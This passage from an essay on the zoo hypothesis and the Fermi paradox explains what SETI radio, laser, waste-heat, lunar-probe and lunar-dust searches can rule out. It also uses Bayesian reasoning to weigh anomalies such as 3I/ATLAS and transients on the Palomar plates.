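Each stage of this journey would change the odds. An otherwise lifeless Solar System would give some support to the sterile universe hypothesis, while life that had begun independently on Mars would count strongly against that hypothesis. Nielsen suggests using the number of separate origins of life as a measure. The result might still mislead us. He imagines a Solar System full of life in an otherwise sterile universe, which would be an even deeper puzzle than the one we have now.

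The equivalence in this thought experiment is temporary because nobody in the populous universe is hiding. If somebody were, finding microbes on Europa would refute the sterile universe but give us no evidence about zookeepers, who might or might not exist in a Galaxy full of microbes. If we visited other stars and found no civilisations, a determined defender of the zookeeper hypothesis could say that the keepers had removed the traces before we arrived.

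But exploration would make this defence harder and harder to sustain. From Earth, a distant civilisation can hide by keeping its radio emissions and waste heat low. To hide from explorers who have landed on its planet, it would have to disguise its cities, its mines and its inhabitants. After enough expeditions, the only version of the zoo hypothesis left would be one in which the keepers controlled everything we saw, which is the planetarium hypothesis. Exploration could therefore refute many versions of the zoo hypothesis, but it could never rule out a deceiver with unlimited power.

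### Unscientific and possibly true

In his 2004 note, Ball classed the laboratory hypothesis under "Philosophy & Religion", along with the idea of an omnipotent god. If a total zoo requires keepers who tamper with our evidence, it belongs in that category too, despite what Ball claimed for it in 1973.

Placing the hypothesis outside science would not make it false, because whether somebody is hiding from us doesn't depend on whether astronomers can find out. Ball insisted in 1985 that an unscientific hypothesis need not be wrong. Haqq-Misra and Kopparapu would rather not discuss deliberate concealment, but they concede that it may be the reason we have found no one.

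## What telescope searches can and cannot rule out

No telescope can reveal a perfectly hidden civilisation, but astronomers can look for ones that send strong signals or use a lot of energy. When they find nothing, they usually report an upper limit. If they examine n stars with a reliable instrument and see no signal, they can say with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than about 3/n of such stars are sending one, so a search of 3,000 stars would give a limit of one in a thousand. Each limit applies only to signals of a particular kind and strength.

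### Radio transmitters

Most radio searches look for narrowband signals, which concentrate their power in a tiny range of frequencies. No known natural source can produce a signal narrower than about a millionth of its frequency, so a narrower one from space would be very hard to explain without technology.

*Results of ten years of UCLA SETI searches* (Margot, 2026) describes a search for narrowband signals with the 100-metre Green Bank Telescope in West Virginia. The search has covered more than 70,000 stars and found about 100 million candidate signals, all of which came from human technology.

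Astronomers describe the strength of a transmitter by the power it would need to produce the same signal if it radiated equally in all directions. The planetary radar at the Arecibo telescope, which focused its power into a narrow beam, reached 2.2 × 10¹³ watts on this measure. Margot's search could detect an equally strong transmitter up to 415 light-years away, and one about 2,300 times stronger up to 20,000 light-years away. Fewer than 6.3 in 100,000 stars within 20,000 light-years have a transmitter of that greater strength permanently pointed at us.

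*Simulating the Stellar Bycatch* (2025) sets a stricter limit by counting background stars that happened to be in the telescope's beam. It uses a model of the Galaxy to estimate that 1,229 observations by Breakthrough Listen, a privately funded search programme, covered about 6.2 million stars. From this it concludes that at most one star system in 100,000 within about 8,000 light-years has a transmitter of the stronger kind. If the same limit applied to the whole Galaxy, there could still be up to about a million of these transmitters.

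These limits also depend on the software. A planet's motion makes the frequency of its signals drift, and some programs detect drifting signals poorly. Margot added 10,000 artificial signals to real data and recovered 94 per cent of them. Margot's simulation of another widely used method recovered only about 25 per cent of signals that drifted by 2 hertz per second, and 6 per cent of those that drifted by almost 9.

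A transmitter that points at us only some of the time is harder still to exclude. If it points at us 1 per cent of the time, Margot's limit weakens a hundredfold, to about one star in 160. *Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (2025) makes the same point about periodic signals, which astronomers could rule out only by watching a star all the time. Astronomers can watch the whole sky at once, but with less sensitivity. The array of antennas in California used in *All-Sky Ultra-Narrowband Spectral Imaging with the OVRO-LWA* (2026) could have detected a transmitter 326 light-years away only if it was about 550 times as strong as the Arecibo radar.

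Narrowband searches would also miss much of what we transmit, because modern communications spread their power over many frequencies. Croft (2026), in *A Wideband Technosignature Search of 210,191 Nearby Main-sequence Stars*, looked for such wideband emission in images from the Very Large Array in New Mexico. Fifty-one of the stars had a convincing match with a radio source. Fifty were known natural emitters, and closer study showed that the last source was not at the star.

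For a typical star, Croft could exclude steady emission above 4 × 10⁸ watts per hertz of bandwidth. Earth leaks about 400 watts per hertz, and Croft quotes an estimate of 400,000 for a Type I civilisation, which uses the energy of a planet. Such a civilisation would have to be a thousand times brighter for this search to detect it.

The best-known estimate of how much remains to be searched is from 2018. According to *Searching for Technosignatures* (Haqq-Misra, Berea and colleagues, 2019), Jason Wright, Shubham Kanodia and Emily Lubar compared the part of the search space that radio astronomers had covered to a small swimming pool, and the whole space to Earth's ocean. The space includes every combination of properties such as direction, distance, frequency and power. Astronomers have searched a good deal more since then. The comparison also doesn't give the chance that past searches would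 have succeeded, because it doesn't account for where in that space signals are likely to be.

The radio results are evidence against civilisations that keep very powerful transmitters running and pointed at us. They provide almost no evidence against civilisations like ours, and none for or against the zoo and dark forest hypotheses, since under both nobody should be running such a transmitter.

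### Lasers

A laser can outshine a star at a single wavelength, so it would appear as an unnaturally narrow spike in the star's spectrum. Fields and Goodman (2025), in *A 2821 Star Optical SETI Survey using ESO HARPS archival data*, looked for such spikes in observations other astronomers had made while hunting for planets. Their software flagged 285 spikes. Most were due to cosmic rays, the instrument, the stars themselves or the faint glow of Earth's atmosphere. No promising spike appeared at the same wavelength in later observations of the same star, but three remain unexplained.

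The initial search used only one observation of each star, so it would have missed any laser pointing elsewhere at the time. Whether a laser is aimed at us matters more than its power. *A Cost-Effective Search for Extraterrestrial Probes in the Solar System* (2025) notes that we could detect a 60-megawatt laser about 100 light-years away, even from a one-second pulse, if it were aimed at us through a 10-metre aperture. By contrast, *Earth Detecting Earth* (2025) calculates that the laser we use to communicate with distant spacecraft would be detectable with today's instruments only within 5.9 light-years, a range that includes no star system but Alpha Centauri.

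A search for laser signals that finds nothing weakens the idea that many nearby civilisations frequently aim lasers at us. But two civilisations could exchange laser messages for centuries without a beam crossing Earth, and civilisations hiding from us, as the zoo hypothesis proposes, would only have to avoid pointing their lasers in our direction.

### Waste heat

Heat is harder to hide than a signal, because the energy a civilisation uses must eventually leave as heat. A swarm of solar collectors around a star, usually called a Dyson sphere after the physicist Freeman Dyson, would absorb starlight and glow in the infrared. If a Type III civilisation built Dyson spheres around most of the stars in its galaxy, the galaxy would look unusually faint in visible light and unusually bright in the infrared.

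In *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. V*, Curtis, Rowland and colleagues (2026) modelled the stars, gas, dust and central black holes of 129 nearby galaxies. Adding Dyson spheres to the models did not explain any galaxy's light better. Tests with artificial data showed that, in galaxies where few new stars are forming, they could detect Dyson spheres absorbing as little as 4 or 5 per cent of the starlight. They concluded that fewer than 2.6 per cent of galaxies have Dyson spheres absorbing a quarter of the starlight.

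Huang, Tao and Zhang (2026), in *WISE/CatWISE Constraints on Dysonian Waste-Heat Technosignatures in Nearby Galaxies*, reached a limit about 160 times stricter by using 19,617 galaxies. They calculated that at most 0.016 per cent of galaxies turn a fifth or more of a Milky Way's starlight into heat at about room temperature. This limit is less secure than it looks, because their method could never produce a detection. They treated all of each galaxy's infrared light as possible waste heat, then counted only the galaxies too faint to exceed the chosen threshold, so any brighter galaxy was left out of the count. Curtis and colleagues also object that Huang and colleagues excluded galaxies with unusual infrared colours, which might include one with a Type III civilisation.

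A civilisation could try to escape infrared searches by releasing its heat at a very low temperature. According to Curtis and colleagues, Brian Lacki examined the extreme case in 2016, a galaxy enclosed by a screen barely warmer than the background radiation that fills space. Lacki found none in a catalogue from the Planck satellite, in a search that covered about three million galaxies. This rules out completely enclosed galaxies, but not civilisations that cover only some of their stars.

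Other galaxies are a useful test because nobody there has an obvious reason to hide from us. The light that Huang and colleagues studied had typically been travelling for more than 250 million years, so it left long before humans existed. If civilisations often grew to use much of a galaxy's energy, we should see some of them elsewhere, even if zookeepers control what we see of the Milky Way. The infrared results therefore count against a version of the zoo hypothesis in which the keepers belong to a common kind of civilisation that uses this much energy. They don't count against keepers who use little energy, or against civilisations that hide from everyone.

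Infrared searches of the Milky Way have produced some candidate Dyson spheres. Wright (2021), in *Strategies and Advice for the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence*, calls Dyson spheres an ambiguous technosignature because they would share many properties with natural dust around a star. In 2024 Matías Suazo and colleagues searched about five million stars and picked out seven red dwarfs that gave off more infrared light than expected. Dyson swarms that absorbed between 7 and 17 per cent of each star's light would fit the data. Korn, Suazo and colleagues (2026), in the third *Project Hephaistos* paper, found that the stars were otherwise ordinary but could not clearly explain the excess infrared light.

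Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues (2026), in the fourth *Project Hephaistos* paper, then observed two of the seven with the James Webb Space Telescope. In both cases the extra infrared came from a dusty galaxy far behind the star. Earlier, blurrier images had merged the two. *Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates* (2026) reports that three of the others have radio sources close by, which also suggests background galaxies. It cites an estimate that such galaxies are common enough to explain all seven candidates as chance alignments. Nobody has shown this for the remaining stars individually, but it is now by far the most likely explanation.

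### From nearby silence to the whole Galaxy

A survey of nearby stars may tell us little about distant ones. In *Bayesian approach to SETI*, Grimaldi and Marcy (2018) built a model to calculate how much it tells us. They treat a radio signal as a shell that expands at the speed of light. If a transmitter ran for 1,000 years, its shell is 1,000 light-years thick, and we can receive the signal only while the shell is passing Earth.

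Let k be the average number of these signals crossing Earth, whether or not we notice them, and let p be the chance that any given transmitter is close enough for our telescopes to detect. On average we should then detect pk signals, and the probability of detecting none is

$$P(\text{silence} \mid k) = e^{-pk}$$

Suppose a search has probability p of detecting any given signal that crosses Earth. Finding nothing makes it very unlikely that the number of such signals is much larger than 1/p, but has little effect on the likelihood of smaller numbers. For a search limited to transmitters within 1,000 light-years, p is less than about one in a thousand, because that region contains such a small part of the Galaxy. If 100 signals cross Earth, an average of less than 0.1 would come from within 1,000 light-years. Even a perfect survey of the region would have a greater than 90% chance of finding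 nothing.

Grimaldi and Marcy did not know even roughly how large k might be, so their prior gives equal weight to each factor of ten. They adjusted it for earlier searches, which they took to have ruled out transmitters like the Arecibo radar within about 40 light-years. By their formula, the probability that k exceeds 100 starts at about a third and would fall to a little over 10 per cent if searches found nothing out to 1,000 light-years. Astronomers would need to find nothing out to about 40,000 light-years to make such transmitters reasonably unlikely anywhere in the Galaxy, and that would take telescopes thousands of times more sensitive than those of 2018.

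We would learn far more from a detection than from silence. If we found just one transmitter like this within 1,000 light-years, Grimaldi and Marcy calculate that more than 100 other signals would almost certainly be crossing Earth, because the only such transmitter in the Galaxy would be very unlikely to be so close.

The conclusion doesn't depend heavily on the smallest value of k that the prior allows. By the same formula, a minimum a million times lower would reduce the 10 per cent figure to about 7 per cent. But the survey is hypothetical. Margot's search could detect an Arecibo-strength signal from 415 light-years away, but only in 151 small patches of sky, so we can't yet draw even the modest conclusion that Grimaldi and Marcy draw from silence within 1,000 light-years.

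The model doesn't cover civilisations that hide, because a civilisation that sends no signals adds nothing to k. It mainly supports the possibility that other civilisations exist and aren't hiding, but are too far away for us to have found them.

### Living planets without technology

Life on a planet would be harder to hide than transmitters, and astronomers could look for it by measuring the gases in the planet's atmosphere. Crawford argues that a planet like Earth might produce a technological species dozens of times over a billion years, so finding many rich biospheres with no sign of technology would hint that civilisations are hiding. But Crawford accepts that astronomers would see the same thing if some barrier kept complex life from developing technology.

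Young civilisations might help us tell the two hypotheses apart. We polluted our atmosphere before anyone thought of hiding, and others might do the same, whereas if the barrier were complete there would be no polluters to find. But we are unlikely to catch one. If a living planet produced 30 technological species in a billion years, and each visibly polluted the air for 1,000 years before hiding, the planet would show pollution 0.003 per cent of the time. We would have to examine about 33,000 living planets to expect one example. The Habitable Worlds Observatory might examine about 25 planets, some of which may be lifeless. Zookeepers might also hide the young civilisations. Crawford thinks we may eventually have to send probes to other planetary systems to settle the matter.

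### When astronomers find something strange

The opposite problem arises when a search finds something nobody can explain. We don't know what an advanced civilisation could do or would want to do, so we can attribute anything to one. Kipping and Wright call this "unbounded explanatory capacity", and their examples range from the structure of the Universe to a door that swings at night. If we count everything we could attribute to aliens as a detection, we will always get one, whether or not aliens exist, and learn nothing.

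Kipping and Wright also say that the alien hypothesis gives any observation a probability close to one. This seems too generous, because the probabilities of all possible observations must add up to one. A hypothesis that allows every observation therefore can't make them all likely. Explaining an anomaly afterwards by appealing to aliens doesn't show that aliens made it probable.

Their remedy is to split the problem into two questions. Is the anomaly really beyond every process we know of, including human activity? And if so, is the cause aliens, or an ordinary process that we haven't discovered yet? Let s be the odds, given the data, that no known process is responsible. Let u be the probability that an undiscovered ordinary process is responsible, if no known one is. The odds in favour of aliens are then

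$$\text{odds} = \frac{1-u}{u + 1/s}$$

The most favourable case for aliens is one where we are certain that no known process can explain the anomaly. Then 1/s is zero and the odds for aliens are (1 − u)/u, so u must be at most 1/11, or about 9.09 per cent, for the odds to reach 10 to 1. If the odds against a known process are only 20 to 1, u must be at most about 4.5 per cent. If they are 10 to 1 or less, the odds for aliens cannot exceed 10 to 1, however well we understand nature.

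Some technosignatures meet this requirement more easily than others. Physicists have good reasons to think nature can't produce extremely narrow radio signals, so u may be small for one that has definitely come from space. The unexplained laser candidates are much weaker evidence. At a late stage, Fields and Goodman had seven spikes they could not explain. They then found that four also appeared in the spectra of other stars on the same night, which pointed to an unidentified source on Earth. After that, it would be hard to argue that the other three have less than a 9 per cent chance of an ordinary cause.

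Classing a source as natural unless it is clearly artificial reduces false alarms, but it can also make us overlook a real signal. Crawford quotes Stanisław Lem's point, from the novel *Fiasco*, that the more theories astronomers have, the harder it becomes to prove that any signal is intentional.

Recent searches have used rules to exclude signals that could be natural. Flares on red dwarfs can look like transmitters, so Croft counted emission from those stars as possibly artificial only if it was extremely strong. Fields and Goodman set aside spectra with more than four spikes as natural stellar activity, although they accepted that a civilisation might use several wavelengths. These rules are sensible because astronomers would otherwise have far too many false candidates to check, but a civilisation that wanted to hide could exploit them by making its activities look natural.

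### The dispute over 3I/ATLAS

In July 2025 astronomers discovered 3I/ATLAS, the third interstellar object seen passing through the Solar System. The Harvard astrophysicist Avi Loeb and two colleagues soon suggested that it might be alien technology, and possibly hostile, as the dark forest hypothesis would predict. They called this largely a teaching exercise, but Loeb later listed further anomalies, and the idea attracted much public attention. NASA and most astronomers said the object was a comet, and it had a cloud of gas and dust around it, as comets do.

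One anomaly was the object's path, which lay within five degrees of the plane of the planets' orbits, though the object was travelling the opposite way around the Sun. An object from a random direction has about a 0.2 per cent chance of such a close alignment. That figure doubles if we include paths in the same direction as the planets, which would have seemed just as suspicious. Many other features might also have looked odd, such as the object's size, chemistry and timing. Kipping and Wright warn that any large set of observations will contain some improbable ones, and that these can make the alien hypothesis look attractive.

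The case for aliens fails on both of Kipping and Wright's questions. Known processes can explain the unusual path of 3I/ATLAS, since a comet can arrive from any direction. Even on the very generous assumption of a 50 per cent chance that no known process could explain the object, the odds for aliens could be no better than even, and they would be 1 to 3 if u were 50 per cent. Astronomers had seen only two earlier interstellar objects, so no one could defend a value of u below 9.09 per cent. Wright recalls that the first of those objects, 'Oumuamua, also led to speculation about alien technology, until planetary scientists showed that it was within the range they would expect for natural objects.

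Astronomers also checked 3I/ATLAS for radio signals. *Narrowband Radio Technosignature Search toward 3I/ATLAS with FAST* (2026) reports that China's 500-metre telescope found none. The analysis starts with a small prior probability that the object carries a transmitter, and allows for the transmitter's unknown strength and the frequencies the telescope did not cover. It also includes earlier null results from the Allen Telescope Array in California. Together, the null results make a strong transmitter at the observed frequencies less likely, but they aren't evidence against a silent probe disguised as a comet. A narrowband signal from 3I/ATLAS, if astronomers had ruled out interference from Earth, would have been far better evidence of technology than the object's path.

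## Searches of the Solar System and messages to possible watchers

Telescopes can detect only civilisations whose light or signals are reaching Earth now. But a probe that broke down on the Moon a billion years ago may still be lying there, and we could find it even if its makers died out long before humans existed.

*Dust to Dust* (Lacki, 2026) uses Earth's history to show how easily a short-lived civilisation can be missed. Humans have broadcast radio for only about a century, so an alien who visited Earth at a random time in the past 4.5 billion years would have had about a one in 45 million chance of arriving while we were broadcasting. We are similarly unlikely to be listening at the right time to hear another such civilisation. But artefacts or debris in the Solar System could, in Crawford's optimistic case, come from any of ten billion civilisations, not just the 1,000 or so that exist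 now.

The Moon is a good place to look, because it has no weather or moving crust to destroy what lands there, and its surface has been collecting material for about four billion years. Large structures in space may not last nearly as long. Lacki calculates that if nobody steered a dense swarm of solar collectors around a star and their orbits became random, the collectors would begin to destroy each other in collisions almost at once. Even a sparse swarm at Earth's distance from a Sun-like star would last only about a million years.

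### The odds that we have missed a probe

Haqq-Misra and Kopparapu worked out how confident we can be that a region contains no alien probe after a search has found none. They had in mind robotic probes one to ten metres across. Let s be the fraction of the region that we have searched at a fine enough resolution to show such a probe. If there is one at a random place in the region, the search misses it with probability 1 − s. If there is none, the search certainly finds nothing. Suppose we start with even odds. Bayes' rule then gives

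$$P(\text{no probe} \mid \text{nothing found}) = \frac{0.5 \times 1}{0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times (1 - s)} = \frac{1}{2 - s}$$

The probability is 0.5 before any search, when s is zero, and reaches 1 when we have searched everywhere. But if the camera is too coarse to show a probe, the search finds nothing whether or not one is there, so the probability stays at 0.5 no matter how much of the region we photograph.

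Haqq-Misra and Kopparapu estimated s for several parts of the Solar System in the early 2010s. The last column follows from their formula.

| Region | Fraction searched well enough | Probability of no probe |
|---|---|---|
| Earth | 0.7 to 1 | 0.77 to 1 |
| Moon | at most 0.5 | at most 0.67 |
| Mars | at most 0.1 | at most 0.53 |
| Asteroid belt | at most 0.001 | at most 0.5003 |

The figure for Earth covers only its surface, and even there they had doubts about caves, jungles, deserts and the oceans. For Mars they wrote "about 0.5 or lower", but their formula can't give less than 0.5 when the starting odds are even.

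These estimates are now out of date. NASA's Lunar Reconnaissance Orbiter was partway through its survey when they were made, and has since photographed nearly all of the Moon at between half a metre and two metres per pixel. Spacecraft have also photographed almost all of Mars, but mostly at about six metres per pixel, which is too coarse to show a small probe. The sharpest camera in orbit there has covered only a few per cent of the planet, so the probability for a one-metre probe is still close to 0.5. In the asteroid belt, the Dawn spacecraft mapped Vesta and Ceres at tens of metres per pixel, which is also too coarse to show a probe of this size.

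The new lunar photographs would bring s close to 1 only if we could recognise a probe in them. Haqq-Misra and Kopparapu point out that a ten-metre satellite and a ten-metre boulder would look much the same from orbit. If we would recognise only one probe in ten, photographing the whole Moon would count as searching a tenth of it, and the probability of no probe would be 0.53. They suggest also looking for spots with an unexpected temperature or mineral composition. Software may help too. In *Micron-Scale Technosignatures*, Pinault, Lacki and colleagues (2026) mention a program that picked out known human landing sites in lunar images without learning from labelled examples.

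These probabilities also depend heavily on the even starting odds. The search contributes only a Bayes factor of 1 − s, so searching half the Moon without finding a probe halves the odds that it holds one. Someone who began with a probability of 0.99 that there was no probe would end at 0.995, while someone who began at even odds would end at 0.67. Even odds also can't apply to every region independently. If each half of the Moon had an independent 50 per cent chance of being free of probes, the whole Moon would have only a 25 per cent chance, so the answer would depend on how we divided it.

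The formula also assumes that a region contains at most one probe. Finding nothing would be much stronger evidence against many probes than against one. If ten probes lay at random places on the Moon, a search of half the surface would miss all ten about one time in a thousand.

For the zoo hypothesis, the most important assumption is that nobody has camouflaged the probes. It enters the derivation where the chance of missing a probe is 1 − s, because this treats any probe in the searched area as found. Suppose instead that a probe has a probability h of escaping notice because of its disguise, even when we search the right place. The chance of missing it is then 1 − s(1 − h), and the result becomes

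$$P(\text{no probe} \mid \text{nothing found}) = \frac{1}{2 - s(1 - h)}$$

If half of all probes have an effective disguise, a complete search that finds nothing raises the probability of no probe from 0.5 to only 0.67. If camouflage is perfect (h = 1), the probability stays at 0.5, as it does when the camera is too coarse.

### Dust that a quarantine might not stop

Crawford's proposed search for industrial debris in lunar soil avoids some of this difficulty, because even careful zookeepers might not be able to keep such debris out. Crawford and Pinault call the smallest pieces Arkhipov particles, after Alexey Arkhipov. They could reach us even if nobody had ever visited or noticed the Solar System.

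Pinault and colleagues, who include both Lacki and Crawford, have worked out the journey in detail:

1. Mining, collisions and the break-up of abandoned structures produce fragments of all sizes. Colliding fragments grind one another down to dust.
2. Starlight pushes on the dust while the star's gravity pulls it back. For large pieces gravity easily wins, but once the push exceeds about half the pull, the grain leaves the system. Around a star like the Sun, this happens to grains about a thousandth of a millimetre across. Most stars are too faint to expel grains of this size.
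3. Thin gas between the stars drags the grains along. They survive for between a hundred million and a billion years before erosion and collisions destroy them. In a hundred million years, gas moving at 10 kilometres per second could carry one up to about 3,300 light-years.
4. A grain that hits the Moon faster than about 5 kilometres per second mostly melts or turns to vapour. Sunlight slows some of the incoming grains, so a small share land gently enough to leave something recognisable. Pinault and colleagues put this share at between 0.02 and 0.3 per cent of the flow in interstellar space.
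5. Small impacts stir the grains into the lunar soil, down to about a metre over four billion years.
6. Somebody collects the soil and looks for grains with a composition or structure that nature doesn't produce, such as an unusual alloy or a pattern of fine layers.

Alien material would be difficult to identify in lunar soil because the soil already contains strange natural grains, and human spacecraft have added paint, metal and plastic. The Apollo missions brought back 382 kilograms of material, equivalent to between a quarter and a third of a cubic metre of soil. Today's laboratories cannot examine every grain in a full cubic metre. *Searching for Extraterrestrial Artefacts on the Moon and in the Solar System* (Pinault, 2024) developed machine-learning methods to speed up the search. In a later demonstration, the software marked ground-up pieces of satellite electronics in imitation lunar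 soil. It can only suggest which grains to examine further, and a laboratory would then have to measure their chemistry and isotopes.

Nobody has yet searched a cubic metre of lunar soil in this way, but Pinault and colleagues calculated what finding nothing would imply. If the expected number of recognisable grains in the sample is λ, the probability of finding none is $e^{-\lambda}$, which is about 5 per cent when λ is 3. An empty sample would therefore exclude, with 95 per cent confidence, any scenario in which the expected number is more than three. On their assumptions about the grains' journey to the Moon, this would mean that suitable Sun-like stars have not typically released more than about a tenth of Earth's mass in long-lived artificial dust over ten billion years.

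Launching a tenth of Earth's mass as dust, in loads of 100 tonnes, would take about twenty launches every second for ten billion years. Humans have sent material out of the Solar System at an average of about 100 kilograms a year. If every suitable star had shed dust at that rate for a billion years, λ for a cubic metre would be about 6 × 10⁻¹³. The search would then almost certainly find nothing, and the Bayes factor between a Galaxy full of such civilisations and an empty one would be practically 1. By the same formula, we would need to examine about an eighth of the Moon's surface, to a depth of a metre, before a null result counted strongly against such civilisations.

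The limit of a tenth of Earth's mass also rests on the optimistic assumption that the search would recognise every grain that lands gently. If impacts and radiation made nine out of ten unrecognisable, the limit would weaken to about one Earth mass. Searching more soil wouldn't help if the Solar System had never passed through any of the dust. If each release spreads over a region only about 330 light-years in radius, we can't exclude releases at fewer than about one in 10,000 suitable stars, however much dust each one produces.

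Finding nothing in a cubic metre would count against hidden civilisations only if they, or others before them, had carried out industry on a huge scale. Such a result would seem to count most against Fogg's interdict hypothesis, because that hypothesis has people living in large space habitats in nearly every star system. It would not count against a single quiet civilisation watching Earth.

We can't rule out that sufficiently powerful zookeepers could hide all such dust from us, but this would be far more demanding than staying quiet and keeping away from Earth. They could keep their own industry clean, and Pinault and colleagues note that G. V. Foster argued in 1972 that advanced civilisations would avoid abandoning large amounts of material. Total concealment would also require every earlier civilisation to have been equally tidy, or somebody to remove the dust it left. The grains arrive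 from many directions over billions of years, and impacts mix them into soil covering 38 million square kilometres. To hide them, the keepers would have to shield the Moon for most of its history, clean it, or tamper with our samples.

Finding an artificial grain would tell us much more than finding none. If scientists could rule out natural and human origins, a single grain would prove that another civilisation had existed in the Galaxy and refute the hypothesis that we are the first. But it wouldn't show that anyone was hiding, since its makers might have died out a billion years ago or never known about Earth.

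The same soil could also contain dust that visitors left deliberately, perhaps as tiny sensors or records. Pinault and colleagues call these Bracewell particles, after Ronald Bracewell, who proposed in 1960 that alien probes might be waiting in the Solar System. They would require far less material than dust drifting in from other stars. If visitors had spread micron-sized grains evenly over the Moon, finding none in a cubic metre of soil would limit the total to about 0.4 kilograms per billion years. A few milligrams would make a 100-square-kilometre patch detectable if we knew where to dig. Otherwise we would need to sample about 380,000 random places to have a good chance of finding it. Visitors could therefore use very little material to leave us something that is hard to find.

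### An invitation to the watchers

If somebody is already watching us, we could ask them to reply. In *A direct communication proposal to test the Zoo Hypothesis*, de Magalhães (2015) suggested broadcasting an invitation on ordinary radio and television. Anyone studying human civilisation would presumably monitor our broadcasts, so we would not need a special transmitter or have to guess which star to aim at. Allen Tough's earlier project, *Invitation to ETI*, put its invitation on a website. De Magalhães thought this less promising because the watchers would need a connection to a computer on Earth to read it.

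He proposed repeating the message on many stations, preferably those with powerful transmitters and those using the ultra-high frequencies once common in television, which escape into space more easily than AM radio. The message would acknowledge the zoo hypothesis, say that we wanted to talk, and perhaps ask for help with dangers such as nuclear war. The watchers could answer on one of the same frequencies, where people would notice, or on a quieter one that astronomers had agreed to monitor.

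Critics of sending messages to other stars worry that we might reveal ourselves to somebody hostile. De Magalhães argued that his invitation would add little risk, since any watchers would already know about us and our stations broadcast constantly. His argument is persuasive about the risk of being discovered, but less so about what might happen if the watchers replied. He accepted that contact could disrupt human societies even if the watchers meant well.

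A genuine reply would show that someone is watching, because an empty Galaxy could not produce one. Somebody on Earth could easily fake a message on a television frequency, so astronomers would first have to show that any reply came from space, for example by tracking the source with several telescopes. If the message answered the invitation and contained information that no human had, it would be hard to explain as anything but a genuine reply.

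Silence would be much harder to interpret. De Magalhães lists three possible reasons for it: nobody is listening, the watchers didn't receive the message, or they received it and chose not to answer. If watchers, supposing they exist, would answer with probability r, the Bayes factor for watchers against no watchers after silence is 1 − r. An r of 5 per cent gives a factor of 0.95, which is about as weak as the evidence from one null survey of the leaky zoo discussed earlier. We don't know r, and it would presumably be zero for Ball's zookeepers, who don't want to be found.

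Repeating the invitation might add very little, because the same watchers would probably have the same reasons for ignoring it. De Magalhães suggests trying again as humanity advances, in case they are waiting for us to reach some milestone. Repeated invitations could at least test particular versions of the zoo hypothesis. Silence would refute the claim that nearby watchers are waiting only for an invitation and would certainly hear and answer one.

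We would also have to wait long enough for a reply. Estimates of how far away our broadcasts can be detected range from about 25 to 100 light-years and depend greatly on the size of the listener's antenna. Some researchers doubt that anyone in another star system could pick them up without an enormous antenna. We would have to wait at least 50 years for an answer from a watcher 25 light-years away, so early silence would be evidence only about watchers in or very near the Solar System.

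De Magalhães adds that if we explicitly asked the keepers for help, heard nothing, and later found that they existed, we would regard them differently. They would have chosen to refuse help, whereas until now they would only have watched without interfering.

### Unidentified objects as leaks

Some people think that unidentified anomalous phenomena, the current name for UFOs, are glimpses of watchers who have failed to stay hidden. Crawford gives three reasons to doubt that the sightings solve the Fermi paradox. Nothing connects an unexplained sighting with extraterrestrials in particular, nobody has persuasive evidence that any sighting was of alien technology, and visitors on Earth today would imply a Galaxy crowded with civilisations, and we see no other sign of them.

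The third reason is weaker against the zoo hypothesis, since its supporters already believe that the Galaxy is crowded and that its inhabitants are hiding. The first two reasons are enough to make the sightings poor evidence. We should expect such reports whether or not anyone is visiting, as with the stories that Deardorff's leaky embargo predicts, so the Bayes factor for the reports as a whole is close to 1. Crawford still thinks that scientists should study unexplained sightings, in case they learn something new.

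### Flashes on old photographic plates

A more measurable claim concerns photographs of the sky taken before October 1957, when the Soviet Union launched Sputnik 1, the first artificial satellite. In the 1950s, Palomar Observatory in California surveyed the sky on glass plates, with exposures of around 50 minutes. Some plates show star-like points that don't appear in other images of the same place. A satellite shining steadily would have left a streak, but a flat surface turning in sunlight could flash for less than a second and appear as a point. If these points came from objects in orbit, humans could not have put the objects there.

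The project that found them, led by the astronomer Beatriz Villarroel, had been looking for stars that vanish. It checked 600 million sources and confirmed no vanished star, but found thousands of these points. In 2025 Villarroel and her colleagues reported fewer of them than expected in the part of the sky where Earth's shadow would darken objects reflecting sunlight at an altitude of about 42,000 kilometres. They also reported a weaker association between the dates of the points and those of both nuclear weapons tests and UFO reports.

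Other researchers objected that the points could be flaws in the plates' light-sensitive emulsion. In 2024 Nigel Hambly and Adam Blair found that nine of the points, from April 1950, were narrower and rounder than the images of stars, which suggested flaws. Villarroel, Solano and Marcy (2025), in *On the Image Profiles of Transients in the Palomar Sky Survey*, answered that a brief flash should also look sharper than a star, because the air and the telescope's small tracking errors blur a star throughout the exposure. Both explanations predict the same shape, so we can't use it to choose between them.

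Yang and Villarroel (2026), in *Microscopy assessment of two multiple-transient candidates*, report that all nine points are on the original glass plate, so the scanner did not create them. The person who inspected the plate noted that the points had sharp edges and lay in a corner, where flaws are more common, and thought it "reasonable to attribute these anomalies to emulsion defects". Yang and Villarroel object that the inspector was comparing the points with steadily shining stars and had not considered flashes. But they agree that magnification cannot distinguish a flash from a flaw in any single case.

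Busko (2026) reports a better test in *Fast Astronomical Transients in Archival Photographic Plates*. In some telescopes, stars away from the centre of the view appear stretched into a comet-like shape, an effect called coma. Busko found the same distortion in the unexplained points, which a flaw in the emulsion would not be expected to produce. This suggests that light passing through the telescope made the points. But Yang and Villarroel describe this evidence as coming from other plate archives, including a German telescope's, so it supports the Palomar claims only indirectly. Busko also says that the distortion does not establish what produced the light.

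The shadow result is the strongest argument for objects in orbit, and the most disputed. Villarroel, Streblyanska and colleagues (2026), in *A Response to paper Critical Evaluation of Studies Alleging Evidence for Technosignatures*, reply to a critique by Watters and colleagues. By their account, the critics say that nobody has verified any of the flashes, that many of the points could be stars, flaws or scanning errors, and that the link with nuclear tests disappears once we allow for when the telescope was operating. The critics also did not find fewer points than expected in Earth's shadow when they used a much more strictly filtered sample.

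Villarroel and colleagues answer that the filtered sample is too small and covers the sky unevenly. In their own sample of 107,875 points, the shortage in Earth's shadow was 7.6 standard deviations from the number expected by chance. With only 4,866 points, the same effect should be about 1.6 standard deviations, which is easy to miss. This is a fair reply to the claim that the shortage has been disproved. They also argue that they don't need to verify each point, since random flaws in the emulsion would not be rarer in Earth's shadow.

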